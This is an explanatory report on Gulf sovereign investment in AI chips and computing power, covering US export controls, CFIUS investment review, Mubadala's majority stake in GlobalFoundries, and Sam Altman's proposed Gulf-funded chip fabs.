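# Gulf and sovereign investment in AI chips and computing power, and US policy on chips as a strategic resource

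## AI chips, who makes them, and the US laws on exporting and owning them

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. US firms design most of them, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and demand has exceeded supply since 2023. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are among the keenest buyers. Both Gulf monarchies have oil money to invest and energy to run data centres, and both want new sources of income to replace oil. They buy the chips and also own stakes in the American companies that design them.

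The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips may go to which foreign buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of stakes in US companies. Both work under laws that Congress passed in August 2018 as parts of a single defence bill, when few people in government saw data centres as a foreign policy issue.

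### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the GB300, the chip that the Gulf's two national AI companies got permission to buy in November 2025, in California. Neither Nvidia nor AMD, its main US rival, has a fab (a factory that makes chips). Their engineers lay out circuits with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which all do much of their work in the United States. The US government can therefore restrict who gets this software, and for about five weeks in mid-2025 it stopped the three companies from selling to China without a licence.

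The finished design goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the leading AI processors. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of this chip family made at TSMC's Arizona site, but at the time such wafers still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

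Packaging limited Nvidia's output more than fab space did in 2023 and 2024. In this step, TSMC mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared silicon base, because a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data if its memory is farther away. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of that memory. According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025), the two Korean firms signed agreements in October 2025 to supply OpenAI's data centres. After packaging, contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the processors into racks of 72, which go to data centres with very large power connections.

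Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could each stop the supply at some step. The US has used that power most, and it can do so at nearly every step because American tools and software are used in all of them. Within their own borders, the Gulf states have only the last step, where land, capital and electricity matter. US export rules also address scarcity. When BIS opened a path for some chip sales to China in January 2026, one condition in the Federal Register text was that the sales must not divert foundry capacity (contract chip manufacturing) from customers in the United States.

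Data centre announcements give compute, the computing power available for AI, in chips, megawatts or dollars. As a rough conversion, a 100-megawatt data centre holds about 35,000 GB300 chips. This fits the plans of Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company. EnterpriseAM reported that Humain's first 50-megawatt site would take 18,000 Nvidia chips, which Middle East AI News identified as GB300s.

Other sources give more chips for the same power. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a 72-chip GB300 server uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run 1,400 servers with 100,000 chips, or 50,000 chips per 100 megawatts. Soliman (2026) uses the same ratio in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, with 500,000 chips per gigawatt. The figures probably differ in what the megawatts include.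 At 140 kilowatts a server, 35,000 chips draw only 68 of the 100 megawatts, and the other 32 would go on cooling, networking, storage and some margin. If a company counts only the power that reaches its computers, it could have over 40 per cent more chips than the conversion gives.

Costs are harder to determine. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion for a 1,000-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi in early 2028, or roughly $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. Epoch expects the site to hold the equivalent of 2.02 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. This figure measures performance, and one newer chip performs as well as several H100s, so it isn't comparable to a count of GB300s.

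### Why US officials call the chips strategic

Researchers have found since about 2020 that language models improve predictably, though with diminishing returns, as developers use more computing power to train them. Soliman concludes from this that the country with the most computing power leads in AI.

The second is that the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. In its October 2022 rule on China, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to the Chinese government's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a more specific concern, that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The narrow supply chain makes a refusal effective, because a buyer whom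 Nvidia must turn down has few alternatives.

The conclusion about China has support in both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". For the Gulf, the same premises lead people to opposite policies. Soliman thinks the US should build as much compute as it can in friendly countries because compute decides the contest. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. Four scholars visited the country for it in late 2024. They thought the chips gave the US leverage, since the Emirati company G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings and removed Huawei equipment to get them.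 But they also warned that a customer in a third country can use a chip over the internet without the hardware moving, and that AI models stored abroad are easier to steal.

An older objection, which a member of Congress passed on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after the 2022 rule, is that foreign firms, including Chinese ones, will make the sales that American firms cannot. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls narrow. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency still promised both to promote American technology around the world and to keep it from hostile users. Most of the arguments over the Gulf are about whether a given sale would promote American technology or let hostile users get it.

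### How an exporter finds out whether a chip needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to write the Export Administration Regulations. Congress exempted these regulations from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments. BIS therefore often issues chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect within days or weeks, and collects comments afterwards.

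US export law covers chips shipped from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Abu Dhabi. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Because every leading fab depends on American equipment, the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip.

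Next comes classification. Each controlled product has an entry in a long list. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. It then multiplies by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied, because most chips run faster on shorter numbers. If different bit lengths give different results, the exporter must use the highest.

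Nvidia's specifications for the H100, for example, list about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a figure that already includes the formula's factor of 2. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers because the chip processes them at half the speed. A GB300 processor performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of around 60,000.

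A second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could order in larger numbers. It uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls in the top tier, 3A090.a, if its performance density is 5.92 or more. The tier below, 3A090.b, covers weaker data centre chips, for which BIS set easier terms.

The destination also matters. BIS sorts countries into groups, most of which it created long before AI was a concern, and a country can be in several at once.

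| Country group | What membership signals | Top-tier AI chips under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 and A:6 | Allies and close partners | No licence on grounds of destination, even for a country that is also in a D group |
| D:1 | National security concern | Licence; BIS presumes approval |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern (in 2023, the UAE and Saudi Arabia among others) | Licence; BIS presumes approval |
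| D:5 | US arms embargo (China among others) | Licence; BIS presumes denial |

A country's group can change for reasons unrelated to chips. D:5 copies the State Department's list of arms embargoes. When the State Department took Cambodia off that list in November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* extended the change to chip exporters. The US can also change a country's group as a favour, as it did in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took the UAE out of D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and put it in A:5, with separate conditions for AI chips.

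The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the rule that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever it operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai has counted as Chinese for this purpose since November 2023.

If an export requires a licence, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying as long as set conditions are met. The 2023 rule created one for the weaker data centre chips and for powerful gaming chips. Sellers to China had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection, but sellers to the Gulf did not have to notify anyone. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that wider access to exceptions does not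 remove the licence requirement. The item stays on the control list, and an exporter who fails to meet a condition has broken the law.

Everyone else must apply for a licence. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, and it generally caps the licence at the quantity on the order. It can also attach conditions on security, use and reporting. Most of the bargaining with the Gulf has been over these conditions, because they can bind a foreign data centre that US inspectors could not otherwise enter.

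### How rules for China came to cover the Gulf

On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first controls on AI chips as a class. The rule created the export classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and required licences for China, with a presumption that applications would be denied. It also barred unlicensed exports of many other items for Chinese supercomputers, and restricted the machines and American staff that China needed to make advanced chips itself. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table of the new entries by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists only three exceptions, for replacement parts, governments, and certain software and technology.

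At first, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia got around the rule by slowing the connections on its A100 and H100 and selling the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with the TPP and performance density criteria described above.

The same revision extended the licence requirement to the Gulf. Since 17 November 2023 the requirement has applied to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reason was that chips might be diverted through these countries to China or another country under embargo. The government had already begun requiring licences by letter for sales to some customers in the Middle East, as Nvidia disclosed in August 2023.

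BIS presumed it would approve Gulf applications unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company, and it expected the whole revision to bring only about 200 extra applications a year. But the presumption of approval set no deadline, and large orders waited on decisions at the top of the US government. The UAE needed a licence for AI chips because it was on a list of countries related to missile technology. Emirati officials who met with CSIS accepted the security case for controls but complained about this classification.

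In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule to ration chips among three tiers of countries, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licenses to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review.

The current rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed the tier system and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-owned buyers are excluded from these requirements but have reporting duties. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS also restored the older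 requirement for the three D country groups and kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for these chips.

The part on remote access, the use of chips over the internet from another country, matters most for a data centre in the Gulf. BIS had asked for comments on this problem in 2023. Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s, or 200 GB300 processors, which fit in less than three racks. The usual allowance for small amounts of US content in foreign-made equipment does not apply, so building the chips into a server abroad does not avoid the licence requirement.

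### How the US reviews foreign investors

Export law governs what leaves the country, while the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment coming in. President Ford set it up in 1975, when Americans worried about what oil exporters, including the Gulf states, might buy with their new wealth. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. In 2006 the committee cleared the state-owned Dubai company DP World to take over terminals at several US ports, but political opposition in Congress led the company to sell them.

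For most of its history, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a US business. Even a minority holder can have control if it can veto important decisions. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 let CFIUS also review stakes that don't give control, if the business deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These stakes come under review if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in decisions about the sensitive side of the business. The act also let CFIUS review some property deals near ports and military sites.

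CFIUS usually cannot review a fund's investment if the fund gets none of those rights. Building a new data centre is also generally outside its authority, because it does not involve buying a US business. Nor does the committee have power over American investment abroad, so when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the government's influence over the deal came from its power to license the chips.

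Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, though many investors file because clearance protects them from a later review. Filing is mandatory, at least 30 days before closing, in two cases. The first is when a foreign investor acquires 25 per cent or more of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government holds 49 per cent or more of that investor. The second is when a covered deal involves a business whose critical technology would need a US export authorisation to go to the investor. The definition of "critical technology" draws on the export control list, including entry 3A090, so BIS can also change who must file when it rewrites a chip entry or moves a country between groups. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

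The committee answers a short filing within 30 days. A full filing gets a 45-day review, then a 45-day investigation if concerns remain. The committee can clear the deal, suspend it or negotiate terms. Typical terms bar the investor from certain technology, require US citizens in security posts or limit the investor's directors. If terms cannot resolve the concerns, the committee refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can forbid the deal or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell. There is no time limit on reviewing a deal that was never filed. In February 2025 President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries, provided the investors keep their distance from China and other adversaries.

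### The Gulf's funds and companies

The Public Investment Fund is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. In May 2025 the fund launched a subsidiary, Humain, which he also chairs, to build data centres and AI models.

G42, the AI company of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, has businesses from data centres to health care. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also controls the company, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The American investment firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake in G42 for about $800 million in 2021, before Microsoft invested. In March 2024, G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, founded MGX to invest in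 AI, and CSIS reports that they expect it to reach $100 billion in assets. Tahnoon heads MGX too, so US officials are dealing with the same man whether they are weighing a chip licence for G42 or reviewing an MGX investment in California.

The government of Abu Dhabi owns all of Mubadala, which therefore meets the 49 per cent test. Mubadala would now have to file if it bought a quarter of the votes in a sensitive US chip company. It made its largest chip investment in 2009, nine years before that requirement existed.

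## GlobalFoundries: a US chipmaker owned by an Abu Dhabi fund

GlobalFoundries is the largest contract chipmaker headquartered in the United States. It has fabs in New York, Vermont, Germany and Singapore, employs about 14,000 people and makes chips for the US military. Mubadala owns nearly three-quarters of the company.

### AMD's factories and IBM's

In 2008 AMD was losing money and could not afford both to design processors and to build the fabs for them. Mubadala had bought about 8 per cent of AMD the year before. In October 2008 AMD agreed to move its fabs into a new company, later named GlobalFoundries. The majority owner would be the Advanced Technology Investment Company, an Abu Dhabi state firm that is now part of Mubadala. The Abu Dhabi side promised $2.1 billion at the start, a third of it for AMD, and at least $3.6 billion more over five years. The deal closed in March 2009, and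 AMD gave up its last shares in GlobalFoundries in 2012.

According to GlobalFoundries' annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*), the purchase covered AMD's manufacturing operations in Dresden, Germany, and a project site in Malta, New York. Abu Dhabi paid for a new fab at Malta, since the 2009 purchase included no working fab in the United States. It also bought Chartered Semiconductor, a contract chipmaker in Singapore, and merged it into GlobalFoundries.

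IBM's fabs were more sensitive because they made chips for US weapons and intelligence agencies. IBM was losing money on the plants, which were at East Fishkill, New York, and near Burlington, Vermont. In October 2014 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the business. GlobalFoundries would also get thousands of patents and a ten-year contract to supply processors for IBM's servers. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had depended on IBM as its only source of secure leading-edge chips.

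### What the US asked of a state-owned supplier

After the dispute over DP World's American ports, Congress passed a law in 2007 that requires CFIUS to investigate any takeover by a buyer controlled by a foreign government, unless senior officials find that it poses no risk. The law applied to both the AMD and IBM deals. GlobalFoundries (2015) announced on 29 June 2015 that CFIUS had cleared the IBM purchase, eight months after the companies made the deal public. The company mentioned no conditions, but CFIUS may have imposed some, since the law keeps its proceedings confidential.

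More is public about the safeguards in defence contracting. A company with a foreign owner must sign an agreement on "Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence" before it can hold a US security clearance. GlobalFoundries warns its investors that breaking its agreements could cost it the clearance and some government business. For a company with a foreign majority owner, US rules offer two main forms:

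- Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps seats on the board of the cleared business, but independent US citizens must outnumber its representatives. A committee of cleared directors and managers controls access to secrets.
- Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands most of its voting power to US citizens whom the government has approved. It keeps a say only in a few large decisions, such as a sale or merger.

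Either form should keep Mubadala's staff away from military chip designs. Export law also requires GlobalFoundries to restrict access to some technology, even among its own employees, and the company may need government approval to move a manufacturing process from one site to another. Some of its government contracts require it to consult the agency before transferring intellectual property developed under them.

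The Pentagon separately accredits individual plants as "Trusted" suppliers. An older company statement reprinted by TechPowerUp listed only the two former IBM sites as Trusted, while GlobalFoundries was still working with the Defense Department on other ways to assure security at its Malta plant. By 2024, according to a statement in Semiconductor Digest, the fabs in both New York and Vermont were accredited. In 2023 the Defense Department gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year supply contract worth up to $3.1 billion. This suggests the department is satisfied with the safeguards, though it had few other American foundries to choose from.

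### Why the company left the most advanced chips

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, although it had begun to install ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines at Malta. Its most advanced chips are still 12-nanometre, while Nvidia's H100 uses a TSMC process from the 5-nanometre family.

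GlobalFoundries dropped its 7-nanometre process for financial reasons. Tom Caulfield, then the chief executive, said that most customers had no plans for 7-nanometre chips and that building enough capacity to compete would cost billions of dollars more. A new process costs about as much to develop for a small producer as for a large one, and TSMC could spread that cost over orders from Apple, Nvidia and many other customers. GlobalFoundries had counted on orders from AMD, but on the day the decision was announced, AMD said that TSMC would make its 7-nanometre products.

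By then Abu Dhabi had already invested heavily in the company. GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) shows that Mubadala made a series of loans to the company between 2012 and 2016. In October 2021, weeks before GlobalFoundries' shares began trading, Mubadala converted the remaining $10.1 billion in loans into equity. It received no new shares, which made little difference because it already owned the whole company. At the end of 2025, GlobalFoundries' accumulated losses since its founding still stood at $12.4 billion.

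IBM sued in 2021, arguing that GlobalFoundries had broken a promise to develop more advanced chips for its servers, and the two companies settled in January 2025. The Pentagon was also worse off, because its main source of advanced secure chips was no longer keeping up with the leading edge. CFIUS's 2015 review did not oblige the owner to keep paying for new generations of chips, or stop GlobalFoundries from agreeing in 2019 to sell the East Fishkill plant to ON Semiconductor, an American company.

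### What it sells to the AI industry

Most of GlobalFoundries' products are made for uses other than AI data centres. In 2025, 39 per cent of its $6.8 billion revenue came from smartphones and other mobile devices, 21 per cent from cars and 18 per cent from household and industrial devices. Typical products are radio chips, power controllers and parts for car radar. Revenue from communications networks and data centres together was $745 million, or 11 per cent of the total, but it was 29 per cent higher than in 2024.

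GlobalFoundries gained a larger role in the AI supply chain in October 2026, with a deal to supply TSMC with silicon interposers. Large-scale production is due to start in 2028, according to Combs (2026), *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*. An interposer is a thin slice of silicon that sits under an AI processor and its memory, and usually holds wiring but no transistors. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand parallel connections, which require finer wires than an ordinary package board, made of resin and copper, can hold. A fab can print these wires on silicon the same way it prints the wiring inside a chip. Other connections run vertically through the interposer and carry power and signals to the board below.

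These wires are thinner than those on a circuit board but thicker than the finest a modern fab can make, so GlobalFoundries can still make them even though it stopped developing leading-edge chips in 2018. Packaging has limited the supply of AI chips before, so a second source of interposers is useful to TSMC and its customers. But TSMC also makes interposers itself and would still assemble the packages. Abu Dhabi will therefore own most of a company that supplies a part of some AI chips, but this won't give it control over who gets the chips.

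GlobalFoundries also makes silicon photonics, which are chips that carry data as light. Large AI systems constantly move data between thousands of processors, and copper wires waste more power as data rates rise. The wavelength of the light limits how small the optical parts can be, so here too the newest manufacturing processes offer little advantage. The company recently bought Advanced Micro Foundry, a photonics manufacturer in Singapore. Singapore's competition regulator cleared the purchase after finding no substantial loss of competition in making chips for pluggable transceivers, the modules that connect equipment to optical fibre (Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore, *CCS Clears the Completed Acquisition of Advanced Micro Foundry Pte. Ltd*, 2026).

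### Mubadala's votes and vetoes

Mubadala owned 81 per cent of GlobalFoundries at the end of 2025. In March 2026 it sold shares for about $1.1 billion, including roughly $300 million worth to GlobalFoundries itself, and its stake fell to about 77 per cent. By the summer the stake was about 73 per cent, according to circuit.news' *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries secures $300M U.S. funding for AI chip technology*. If GlobalFoundries issues new shares to give the US government the 4 per cent stake it promised in October, Mubadala's stake will drop to about 70 per cent.

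Each share carries one vote, whoever owns it. The company is registered in the Cayman Islands, where the largest decisions, such as a merger, generally need two-thirds of the votes cast, and Mubadala can still reach that alone. An agreement from 2021 gives it further rights. It nominates a majority of the directors, and until its stake falls below 30 per cent, the company needs its consent to:

- hire or dismiss the chief executive, the finance chief or the top lawyer
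- buy or sell businesses for more than $300 million in a single deal
- borrow more than $200 million, with some exceptions
- issue shares, with customary exceptions
- merge, wind up the company or materially change its business.

Mubadala can nominate most of the board as long as it keeps half of a block of shares that the agreement describes as its own, apparently the shares it held when the company went public. If so, it could sell down to about 43 per cent of the company and still nominate most of the directors.

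Mubadala has also supplied managers, including Tim Breen, now the chief executive, who came to GlobalFoundries on secondment from the fund and became an employee only in January 2025. According to Mubadala's *MIC 2019 Annual Review Brochure*, the fund's board is responsible for delivering on the Abu Dhabi government's "development and diversification priorities". The chairman at the time was Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who is now president of the UAE.

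### From grants to shares

GlobalFoundries has received American subsidies despite its foreign ownership. In November 2024 the Commerce Department promised it up to $1.5 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. The money was for expanding the Malta fab, building a second one beside it and modernising the Vermont plant. The department added $75 million for packaging in January 2025, and New York State agreed to provide $570 million. GlobalFoundries receives the federal money in stages, and by the end of 2025 it had received payment for the first two.

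In June 2025 GlobalFoundries announced a plan to invest $16 billion. The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries plans $16bn investment to expand US semiconductor manufacturing* (2025) named Apple, SpaceX, AMD and General Motors among its customers. According to the company's annual report, the spending will be spread over ten years or more and depends on demand and government funding.

The Trump administration began to ask for shares in return for public money. In May 2026 the Commerce Department chose GlobalFoundries for a $375 million award to make chips for quantum computers, in exchange for a 1 per cent stake, according to UAE Perspectives' *GlobalFoundries Wins $375M Quantum Grant from US Commerce Department* (2026). The department signed the final award, for up to $375 million, in September (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award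 with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). A $300 million award for silicon photonics, reported on 31 July in The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries wins $300 million US award to develop faster chips* (2026), brought the government about 1 per cent more.

A far larger sum is to come from Japan, which promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal. On 14 October 2026 GlobalFoundries announced that up to $21 billion of this would pay for two new fabs at Malta. *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first should open in 2029 and that the partners will decide on the second before the end of 2028. Each could process about 900,000 wafers a year, for cars, industrial equipment and communications networks. *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the company's earlier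 federal funding will now go to other semiconductor investments.

The US government and Japanese interests will own the new fabs, and GlobalFoundries will run them and earn fees for at least 20 years. Mubadala will therefore control the operator but not the buildings or machines. In a separate agreement, the Commerce Department gets about 4 per cent of GlobalFoundries. Breen said this would raise the government's stake from 3 to 7 per cent. The stakes reported for the two earlier awards add up to only about 2 per cent, and rounding may explain the difference. *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a share price of $48.99 on the day of the announcement, at which the two awards together would have bought 2.5 per cent of the company.

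### The US government as a shareholder

These stakes were modelled on the one in Intel, the largest American company that both designs and makes its own chips. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can also buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its factory business.

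Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should share in the profits when public money helps a company. A lasting public stake may also reassure customers that the government won't let the company fail.

Buying shares in a company doesn't subsidize it the way a grant does. A grant lowers the cost of building a fab in New York, whereas a company that sells shares at the market price gets only what another investor might have paid. At October's share price, the stake the government got for its two research awards was worth roughly as much as the awards, so they were more like share purchases than gifts. In Intel's case, the government also dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on grants it had already paid. It gained a share of Intel's future value but lost some of its power to make the company build what it had promised.

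Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that politics would start to drive Intel's business decisions. Intel told investors that the stake could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76 per cent of its revenue, and expose it to foreign rules on subsidies. The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because it will hold 7 per cent of GlobalFoundries while its Bureau of Industry and Security polices the company's exports. In November 2024 the bureau fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending $17.1 million worth of wafers to a Chinese company on a US blacklist without a licence. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. A large fine in a similar case would reduce the value of the department's shares.

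The US government has 7 per cent of the votes, too few to outvote Mubadala. Its influence over GlobalFoundries still comes mainly from export licences, security clearances, defence contracts and subsidies, all of which it had before it owned any shares. Mubadala can veto the issue of new shares, so Abu Dhabi very probably had to approve the government's stake.

### What majority ownership has given Abu Dhabi

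Mubadala has had most of an owner's usual powers. It has chosen directors and managers, withdrawn the company from the most advanced chipmaking, sold a plant that once supplied the Pentagon and taken cash out through share sales. The United States also benefited, since Abu Dhabi funded the Malta fab and covered years of losses. No private American investor made a comparable commitment to contract chipmaking in those years.

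No US agency has publicly accused Mubadala of using GlobalFoundries to obtain military technology. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because such a case might stay secret, and the UAE has been a US partner throughout. The safeguards would face a harder test if the two governments fell out over something the company could supply or withhold.

Some American critics of Gulf investment worry most about technology reaching China. GlobalFoundries is working with a Chinese foundry so that its customers can have chips made in China for the Chinese market. European chipmakers without a Gulf owner have made similar arrangements, so the Chinese market probably explains the plan better than Mubadala's ownership does.

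Owning GlobalFoundries has not helped the UAE buy advanced AI chips. The company does not make them, and the 2023 licence rules applied to Emirati buyers regardless of Abu Dhabi's ownership. It has not brought chipmaking to the Gulf either. Around 2010, Abu Dhabi planned to build a fab near the city's airport and start production in 2015. The fab never opened, and in 2026 all four of GlobalFoundries' manufacturing sites are still in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

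## Sam Altman's plan for chip factories paid for with Gulf money

In late 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was asking Gulf investors to fund a new chip company. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on Nvidia's processors, and Altman feared the AI industry would not have enough of them by the end of the decade. The plan soon grew to include a worldwide network of chip factories, which were never built. But the proposal, and talks TSMC and Samsung reportedly held with the UAE, led US officials to work out their concerns about an advanced chip plant in the Gulf.

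Most of what is known about the plan comes from journalists citing unnamed people. OpenAI has confirmed only that it discussed expanding the supply of chips, energy and data centres, and that it was exploring projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From Project Tigris to a network of fabs

The South China Morning Post's *Before OpenAI ousting, CEO Altman tried to raise billions* describes the plan's first version, a company code-named Tigris that would produce AI chips to rival Nvidia's. Altman had not yet formed the company when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within a week and resumed fundraising.

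By January 2024 Altman wanted factories as well. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, reported that the factories would be spread around the world and that leading chipmakers would be partners. This would be much more expensive than designing chips and paying other companies to make them, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft were doing. The talks with G42 alone had focused on raising $8 billion to $10 billion. Altman had also spoken to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and Microsoft was said to be interested.

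The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* (2024) reported that Altman was also in talks with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, and TSMC. Tahnoon also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with about $800 billion. OpenAI would be the venture's main customer, but it was unclear whether OpenAI would own it. According to GZERO Media, Altman wanted Middle Eastern investors to fund the plants and TSMC to "build and run" them.

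MGX was considering an investment within days of its launch in March 2024, DCD reported, and OpenAI was also in funding talks with Temasek, a Singaporean state investor. Altman went to governments because the sums were too large for the venture capital firms that usually fund technology companies, according to a Financial Times passage quoted by OODA Loop.

### The $7 trillion figure

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the fabs together. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were about $527 billion, so $7 trillion equals about 13 years of sales at that level. Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024) called such numbers "preposterous". Quartz reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,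 objected that chips keep getting faster, so estimates of future spending shouldn't assume that computers will stay as fast as they are today.

Altman denied the $7 trillion figure. In the SemiWiki forum thread *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*, the site's founder, Daniel Nenni, recalled that Intel's chief executive had asked Altman about it at a company event, and that Altman answered that you can't believe everything you read.

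The fullest account is a New York Times article that drew on nine people close to the talks and ran in the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Two people briefed on Altman's visit to TSMC's headquarters said he told executives there that his vision, which included 36 fabs as well as data centres, would take $7 trillion and many years. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had never considered "multitrillion-dollar projects", but that the world might spend trillions on AI infrastructure over several decades.

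The two sides may have been talking about different things. The article puts the cost of a fab at up to $43 billion, so 36 would cost at most about $1.5 trillion. Most of the $7 trillion must have been for something else, presumably data centres and power. Altman probably did use the $7 trillion figure, but as an estimate of the cost of a worldwide build-out rather than a sum he expected to raise. If so, OpenAI's denial was still too sweeping.

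### What Washington would have had to approve

Altman told some potential partners that he could not go ahead without US approval, according to a February 2024 Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral. He had already met Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary. Her department would not discuss the meeting.

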